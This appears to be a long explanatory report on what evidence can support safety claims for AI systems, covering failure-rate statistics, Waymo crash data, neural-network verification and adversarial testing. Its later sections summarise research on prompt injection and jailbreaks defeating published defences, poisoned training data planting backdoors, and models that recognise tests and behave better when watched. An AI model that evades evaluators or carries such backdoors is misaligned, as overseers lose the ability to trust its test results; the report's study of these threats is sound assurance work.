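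The 90% needs its own evidence, which might come from the supplier's track record. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a supplier whose last n products all succeeded has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so eight successes in a row would give exactly 90%. But each of those eight products would have to be known to meet the limit, and establishing that for each one is the same problem as establishing it for the new product. The new product would also have to be similar to the old ones, and in 1993 there was no accepted measure of similarity for software.

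A prior like this is much easier to defend for the gate than for the model. A gate might be a few dozen lines of code that several people can read, whereas nobody can credibly be 90% sure that a learned model has no dangerous inputs. This kind of reasoning can also give stricter results than necessary. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* proposes ways to reduce excessive conservatism, but also suggests that harsh results can usefully warn regulators about claims based on looser reasoning.

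### A large sample from the wrong river

These calculations are valid only if the trials represent the operating domain. A trial in a dry August includes no storms or snowmelt, so its 30,000 proposals without a failure put no bound on the failure rate in either condition.

A tester can learn little about rare conditions even from a fair sample. Suppose storms affect 5% of the year's proposals. If a tester draws 30,000 proposals evenly from the whole year, about 1,500 will come from storms. If none of those fail, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate in storms is at most one in 500. To show that it is at most one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 storm proposals, which would take about 20 months to arrive.

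Proposals made 86 seconds apart are also not independent, because the river has hardly changed between them. If some state of the river lasts for a day and makes the model propose hazardous doses throughout, a month's trial contains closer to 30 independent trials than 30,000. A month without hazardous proposals would then show only that such days make up less than about 10% of all days. Testers should therefore report how many different conditions they covered as well as how many proposals they checked.

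Conditions can also change after a sound test. The National Academies report that AI models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside the range of their training data. The dosing system would propose a dose for water unlike any in its tests as readily as for ordinary water.

A model can perform much worse at a new site than its developer reported. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The study measured how often the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study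 found 0.63. At the alert setting examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have been misled either way, and a larger sample from Epic's original sites would not have helped.

### What Waymo's average shows

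Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has one of the largest safety records of any AI system. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in comparable areas. That amounts to roughly 180 injury crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 15% by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

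Independent research supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would typically report to the police. The second figure varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The average was therefore weak evidence about Austin. Waymo's later figures for Austin are encouraging, with 84% fewer injury crashes, but they don't cover all the crashes that people would typically report.

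Percentages like these depend on the human drivers as much as on the cars. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, found that human drivers on freeways had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 1.5 would be 38% below the human rate in Atlanta but at more than twice the human rate in Phoenix. Scanlon and colleagues also warn that a good record in minor crashes may not predict the record in severe ones, because the two involve different types of collision.

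On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited Waymo for "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

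The ban is consistent with the crash record because the two concern different events in different places. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash rate, however often this happens. The human benchmark behind the 82% also leaves out freeways. Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in California only in November 2025, and a year later it had opened them to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The average is strong evidence about injuries on city streets but very weak evidence about roadworks on freeways.

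The three cars at the closure also show why it matters whether failures are independent. Cars with the same software can be expected to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas it would be an odd coincidence if three human drivers made the same mistake on the same day. Millions of miles on other roads provide almost no evidence about a flaw of this kind.

The software also changed during those 271 million miles. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, as saying that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation requires that many miles without a death. It also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Strigini put it in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The latest version may well be safer than the average, but we can't tell that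 from the average alone.

California left the cars on surface streets, where the evidence is good, and restricted them where it is poor. This seems a reasonable use of an operating domain. The restriction could still lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more on freeways than the cars would. The published comparison has no freeway benchmark, so it cannot show whether this would happen.

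### What a rate claim should contain

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks for explicit claims about dependability. A rule should require any provider that claims a failure rate to state the event, domain, exposure, confidence level and sampling method.

The event counted should be the harm itself, such as a dose above a stated limit reaching the mains, and near misses that could have led to it. If the waterworks also counts hazardous doses that only the operator stopped, it will discover a weak gate before anyone is poisoned.

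The operating domain should list the conditions the trials covered, with a separate bound for each condition in which the risk could plausibly be higher. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, propose using operating domains, a concept from automated driving, to write restrictions of use for high-risk AI in general. Under such a restriction, a supplier with no storm data could sell the dosing system only for use in calm weather.

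Exposure means the number of trials, the number of failures and the version of the system in each trial. The provider should count abandoned and failed runs too. It should also state how many separate storms or sites the trials included, so that an assessor can judge how independent the trials were. Monitoring has to continue after approval because the model and the river can change.

The authority should set the confidence level, because it changes how much testing is needed. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 proposals without a failure at 99% confidence, 30,000 at 95% and only 7,000 at 50%. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. A provider free to choose the level could cut its trial from a month to a week by dropping from 95% to 50%, and still report the same limit on the failure rate.

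In describing its sampling method, the provider should state who chose the trials, how they were chosen, and which came from a simulator. A random draw from a full year of operation is much better evidence than a month that the supplier picked. For simulated trials, the provider should also show how it checked the simulator and the oracle against the real plant.

The trials will often support a much weaker limit on the failure rate than the use requires. The provider should then report the limit the trials support instead of filling the gap with a statement about good practice. If a town needs a limit of one in 10 million and the trials support only one in 10,000, the water authority can refuse the system, restrict it, openly accept the higher risk, or ask for a different kind of evidence, such as a proof about the gate.

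## What can formal verification prove?

A formal guarantee establishes that the output satisfies a written property for every input in a defined set, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone has tried. Proof can therefore support claims that testing cannot practically support. The waterworks would need 82 years of clean results to show that fewer than one proposal in 10 million puts a hazardous dose into the mains. A proof that the gate never passes a dose above, say, 5 milligrams per litre would cover every possible proposal. But it would cover only that limit, and much of this section concerns the difference between the limit and the harm it is meant to prevent.

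### Bounding and splitting

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of the network or find a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

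Two nodes are enough to show the method in this example, adapted from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Let x be the difference between the river's cloudiness and its usual level, on a scale from −1 to 1. One node computes a = ReLU(x), the other computes b = ReLU(−x), and the output, a change in the dose, is a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier begins by bounding each layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the output is at most 1, because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every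 input, so the property holds. With a limit of 0.8 instead, the verifier would have found the counterexample x = 1.

Splitting quickly becomes slow because each ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In practice, tighter bounds help a great deal, and modern verifiers get them by bounding each node with a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the example, a is never above (1 + x)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without any splitting.

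### From collision avoidance to photographs

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then compressed the table about a thousandfold by training 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers describing the two aircraft. Earlier verifiers could handle perhaps 20 nodes, but Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these prototype networks, for example that they never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is within a certain distance and on a collision course.

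The networks have been a standard test for verifiers ever since. The annual competition for these tools includes 186 problems about these networks, which originally took between seconds and days each, with some never finishing. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties true and 47 false (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

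Across the whole main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The year before, the best tool settled 2,575 of 2,699 (95%), according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers added harder problems between the two years, so the percentages do not show a trend.

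Easy problems raise these averages. Almost a third of the 2026 problems concern two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled all of them. It settled 63% of the problems on a set of image classifiers that included deliberately hard cases. The winner also settled all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle, but some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. In another set, the task is to determine whether a classifier for indoor robots keeps its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

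Large language models are far beyond what these tools can verify. The most similar models in the competition are image models of the same general design, cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winner settled 123 of 200 problems about them, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, and the designers of this set had filtered out most problems with findable counterexamples. The competition's results therefore can't establish whether ACT's perfect score reflects a breakthrough or a bug.

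Verifiers are ordinary software, so a verdict from one is weaker evidence than a proof that someone else can check. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A provider can deal with most rounding problems by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs, such as 4.9 milligrams instead of 5.

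### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers have to reason about the inside of a network, so large networks defeat them. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The system's answer then cannot change as long as an attacker alters the image by less than the distance

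R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top answer's position on the curve from 1.28 to 1.28 − d/σ and raises the runner-up's from −1.28 to −1.28 + d/σ. At d = 0.64 both positions reach zero, a probability of one half each, so the runner-up can tie with the top answer.

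Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's numbers, which range from 0 to 1. A typical photograph in this research has 150,528 numbers. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change every number by 0.0016, which is less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, or change a single number by 0.64. A small sticker that shifts 300 numbers by 0.5 each changes the image by a distance of 8.7, so the certificate does not cover it.

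The certificate is also statistical. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it from samples and attaches a confidence level, as with a failure rate. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives a p_A of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.4 for σ = 0.5. A hundred times as many copies, all with the same answer, would raise R only to about 2.0. Adding noise can also increase R, but it hides more of the picture, which lowers p_A. The certificate covers only the smoothed system. If a provider certifies that version but ships the plain network, which runs much faster, the certificate does not apply to the product.

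### What a correct proof can miss

Many of these proofs and certificates concern robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Such a proof can hold for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Training a network to be provably robust also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on a classifier for small photographs that was trained to give provably stable answers when each colour value changes by up to 8 of 255 steps. It classified about 57% of the test images correctly, and its answer was both correct and provably stable for only 35%. For changes of up to 2 steps, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%.

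A property can also leave out part of the harm. Engineers at the waterworks could correctly prove that the gate blocks every dose above 5 milligrams and still not reduce the 5% of hazardous proposals that it wrongly admits. Too little chemical in cloudy water is also hazardous, so if the property sets no minimum dose, the town would still get bad water.

Proving properties of a model may also not be enough to show that the system around it is safe. One much-studied property of the collision-avoidance networks is that they order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But an aircraft takes time to turn, and a second later the network may change its advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analysed the aircraft and the networks together. It started from near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart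 at the same height, and calculated backwards second by second to see whether any of these could follow from a safe starting distance. It still found collisions, even though it assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that aircraft in service are unsafe, but five years of work on proving the networks' properties had not revealed whether they prevented collisions.

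Finally, attackers can use inputs outside the set that the proof covers. A guarantee for small changes to a sensor reading gives no protection against someone who replaces the reading altogether. The limit of 0.64 on changes to a photograph is there to make the proof possible. It constrains a real attacker only if something else enforces it, such as a physical barrier or a range check on the input.

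### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes closing the first two of these gaps by proving claims about effects in the world. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Bak and Tran's study is a small working example. Its world model is a set of equations for how aircraft move, its specification is the 500-foot distance, and its verifier is the backward calculation.

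One objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. The equations for two aircraft fit on a page, but no equations predict what a million people will do with an AI assistant's advice, or what a new molecule will do in the body. A proof cannot rule out harm that happens in a way the model omits.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. A model of a treatment plant has to include flow, mixing and chemistry, but not the town's politics. Engineers can also make a model conservative by including a range of outcomes, such as any flow between two extremes, instead of a single prediction.

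This reply is convincing for the waterworks but much less so for a general assistant, where the specification is as hard to write as the model. Even at the waterworks, doubt about the model limits how much assurance the proof can give, just as a small doubt can outweigh a very low claimed failure rate in conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are only 99% sure that their model is right, more proof cannot reduce the remaining 1% of doubt, although trials at the plant might.

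World models are also more useful for finding danger than for ruling it out. Bak and Tran's generous assumptions strengthened their result, because a system that fails with perfect sensors is unlikely to do better with poor ones. If they had proved the networks safe under the same assumptions, a regulator would have learned little about real flights. An assessor should therefore check whether the assumptions are more or less favourable to the system than real conditions.

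### Is specification now the main limit?

Proof has been rare in industry partly because it took experts so long, but that is changing quickly. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, in a form that a computer can check step by step. People relying on such a proof need to trust only the program that checks it, which is much smaller than the AI that wrote it.

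AI is now also used to build verification tools. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers. The winner, which builds on years of published research, settled 56 more. Vibecheck's results are only test evidence of its reliability, since nobody has proved its code correct.

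For ordinary software, such as the software that controls a gate, specification is probably the main limit now, or soon will be. Unlike a famous conjecture, which already has an agreed statement to prove, a gate starts with a vague wish for safe water that somebody has to turn into numbers. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if those numbers are wrong. AI can help draft specifications, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would not let it approve them. They want people to check each draft for consistency, trace it back to the system's requirements, and compare it with the system's actual behavior.

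Better specifications would not be enough to verify neural networks. Zheng and colleagues see severe problems of both scale and specification in verifying large models directly, and recommend proving properties of the components and interfaces around them instead. Many desirable properties are also false of the networks being tested. In one 2026 problem set on traffic-sign classifiers, the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any. In another, on whether the outputs of the collision-avoidance networks move in a consistent direction as inputs rise, four tools refuted all 50 properties. When a property is false, no proof method can establish it, so the developer has to change the network or add safeguards around it.

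### Claims that a rule can require providers to prove

A rule can reasonably require proof where an engineer can write the property as a formula, bound the inputs, and run existing tools on the component. The code of a gate or fallback usually qualifies, as do many small networks with numerical inputs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft parts maker, gave the competition networks that estimate how long a part will last, and properties to check, such as the range the estimate should fall in for given readings. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, finding counterexamples for 17. If the dosing model is of similar size, its supplier should try to prove that the dose stays between two limits, or that it never falls as the water gets cloudier.

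A rule should not require proof that a language model is harmless or that an image classifier is robust in general. Providers could comply only by narrowing the claim to something a tool could prove, and the regulator would receive certificates that cover differences of only hundredths of a millimetre. Robustness certificates are still useful for a classifier that faces small disturbances, if the provider reports the distance, the noise level, the number of samples and the share of inputs certified.

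The assessor needs each proved property in plain language as well as in symbols, because the plant's chemist is more likely than a logician to notice a missing lower limit. The provider should also state the input set, the model version, the assumptions about everything outside the model, and what enforces the limits on the inputs. Where the tools allow, the proof should be in a form that an independent program can check. The provider should report refuted and unsettled properties in the same file as the proved ones, because a provider that tries ten properties and reports only the three it proved hides the most useful results. Each new version of the model needs its own proof, because retraining changes the weights. For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, this takes at most a few minutes of computing per property.

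## How does an adversary change what a test shows?

If an AI system fails on 0.1% of attempts, ordinary users will see about one failure in every 1,000 uses. An attacker who needs only one failure and makes 5,000 independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. The probability reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

An average failure rate therefore can't support a security claim, since attackers pick the inputs that work. The calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, so it understates the risk from many real attacks. It can overstate the risk if all 5,000 attempts are variations on one bad idea, since they would then probably fail together.

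Averages over attacks have the same weakness. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of queries in an automated test of such attacks, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it was, but an attacker who made 330 independent attempts at the new rate would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, OpenAI reports a more useful figure, which counts the defence as successful only if the model withstands every attack in a budget of n.

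### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend

A threat model has to cover all four, because each changes what the test should look like.

Attackers at the waterworks might want to poison the town, waste the plant's chemicals or steal its passwords, and a test against one of these goals gives little evidence about the others. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had a clear goal, since any wrong label counted as a success. Attacks on language models usually aim for "harmful" output, and *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as harmful is subjective. A provider should instead define the attacker's goal as an event that others can recognise, such as a dose above 5 milligrams per litre reaching the pump.

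In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers by what they know. Some have the whole model, some see the scores it gives to possible answers, and some see only the answers. They also follow an old rule of cryptography by assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. This is a sensible default for regulators too, since documents leak and suppliers sell the same product to many customers.

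An attacker's reach is every channel the attacker can write to. At the waterworks, this could be a sensor or the training data. If the supplier adds a language model that reads contractors' maintenance reports and suggests dosing settings, the attacker's reach also includes the text of those reports. Certified distances for images cover only changes to the input up to a set size, but researchers who study language models almost always assume the attacker can enter any text, because any text could turn out to cause a violation.

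Finally, an attack takes attempts, computing, time and skilled labour. If a test uses less of these than a plausible attacker would have, passing it is weak evidence that the system can resist attack.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or generic search programs not adapted to the defence, and most had found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method to suit each defence, let automated searches use the result of each attempt to improve the next, and gave those searches plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

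| How the defence works | Defences tested | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

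On a fixed list of attacks, the two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Developers often use known attacks to build a defence, so blocking similar attacks mainly shows that the defence handles attacks its developers had already seen.

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The attackers' combined success rate is the relevant figure for a chatbot open to the public, but it probably overstates the danger to a plant where a dozen contractors can submit reports.

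These percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Each defence had its own benchmark, so the figures aren't comparable, and the search against the detectors used their confidence scores, which an outsider often can't see. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But the study undermines treating a near-zero score on a fixed list as evidence of security.

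Training against attacks can work better if the attacker keeps adapting during the training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to do this. It also tests GPT-6 Astra on a fixed list of jailbreaks, with half the prompts coming from an attacker whose output was never in the training data. This is good practice because it tests whether the defence works against new attacks.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

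*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from persistence. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each, one AI model, the defender, has a job such as answering support tickets, and another, the attacker, controls part of what the defender reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts each round with no memory of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in 945 contests.

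In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude or GPT, and succeeded in 1% of contests against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests stopped. (These are revised figures. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

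A constant 1% chance per round would produce a 14% success rate after 15 rounds, so the rise alone does not show that the attackers learned anything. A controlled comparison on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same 15 attempts without that history succeeded in none. However, Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios to let attacks emerge over several rounds, so the gap between success rates after one round and after fifteen might be smaller for other tasks.

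The overall rates also don't show how much results varied between tasks. In a repeat with more contests, Claude disclosed a secret password in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3, but Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 and Claude in none. A buyer who chose Claude to guard passwords because of its lower overall rate would have picked the weakest of the three models for that job.

An operator can try to limit the number of attempts. If the waterworks blocks a contractor's account after ten rejected reports, a 0.1% failure rate gives each account only about a 1% chance of success. But attackers can sometimes practise elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs, which worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. An attacker with access to another copy of the product can therefore find a working attack there first, and may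 then need no more than ten attempts against the waterworks.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also act before anyone tests the system, by planting examples in its training data. They often aim to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models. Later experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, used a more dangerous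 backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The number needed may differ for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. But a provider's assurance that 99.99% of its data is clean would do little to rule out a backdoor.

Tests of the finished model can easily miss a backdoor, because the attacker wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. An eight-letter trigger could be any of about 209 billion strings. Making trials more realistic doesn't help in the way it would with a rare natural failure, because the trigger may never occur in real use until the attacker supplies it.

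Checks on training data can also miss poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

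Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on them need not link German to the name in particular. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the trait, so the name becomes the feature that separates the two sets. In a further experiment, the poison paired answers that gamed a task's grading with a prompt asking for such answers. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but left the rate under an ordinary prompt about the same.

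The effect does not always occur. One of the models learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once it had 100,000 of them, and all of these models are small. Still, the effect means that a reasonable-looking check could fail. A supplier could train a trial model on a contractor's data, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding the data to its own clean examples.

Auditors therefore need to examine the final mixture of data and find out who could have altered each part of it. A waterworks that trains a model on its own logs can list everyone with permission to edit them, but a provider that trains on the public web should state in its threat model that it can't list everyone who could have altered its data.

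### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead without an outside attacker if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A language model might have it, but a dosing model that takes in a few sensor readings is unlikely to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

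Developers describe the same problem in their system cards, the documents in which they report a model's safety tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness much more often than earlier models had. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

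An outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention this case in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary conversation in six openly available models. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no verbal sign of awareness. A tester who searches the output for remarks about being tested could therefore miss most of the model's awareness. However, the probes may partly have detected style, because the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from an honesty benchmark.

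A model's recognition of a test matters for assurance only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found stated awareness has a limited effect on what models do. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

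The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although suppressing the features may also have had other effects.

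These findings are compatible, partly because Knecht and colleagues' result concerns awareness that models put into words. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The gap between test and ordinary settings was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one. The experiment shows that models can still behave differently in tests when their reasoning no longer mentions testing. It can't show how common this is, because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately.

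An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of the model Qwen3-32B, separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the reasoning treated the request as a test of ability. If a set of tests produces both kinds of reasoning, the overall effect could look small.

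Regulators can still use behavioural tests despite this. If a model fails a test that it recognised as one, the failure is still strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. The most direct remedy is to run matched tasks with and without signs of testing and report the difference in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists further measures, such as making test environments resemble real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data.

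### When can adversarial testing stop?

A provider could fairly object that adaptive testing has no natural end. In a test of ordinary use, the claimed failure rate determines how many trials the tester needs, but attackers who find nothing in a month could always spend another month or call in a second team. Nasr and colleagues concede that no such test can prove a defence robust, even if every attack fails. Rando and colleagues add that developers often update hosted models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test on the same system. A provider that hires excellent attackers may also report more failures than a careless competitor with a worse product.

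The usual reply is to fix the budget, access and effort beforehand and report them with the result. For example, a provider could report that six experienced testers, given the full design, four weeks and 100,000 queries, failed to get a hazardous dose to the pump. Another team could check that claim, and a regulator could compare it with a competitor's. Jain and colleagues limited their test to 15 rounds to save computing, but they reported the limit and that success was still rising, so readers can judge what a longer test might have found.

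This answers the complaint that the duty is endless, and most of the complaint about comparisons. It doesn't turn the result into a probability that the system is safe, because the rule of three depends on trials that resemble future use, and the next attacker is not a random draw from the provider's testers. The variety of attackers matters as well as the amount of effort. When Jain and colleagues pooled three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker did, although the pool had three times as many contests.

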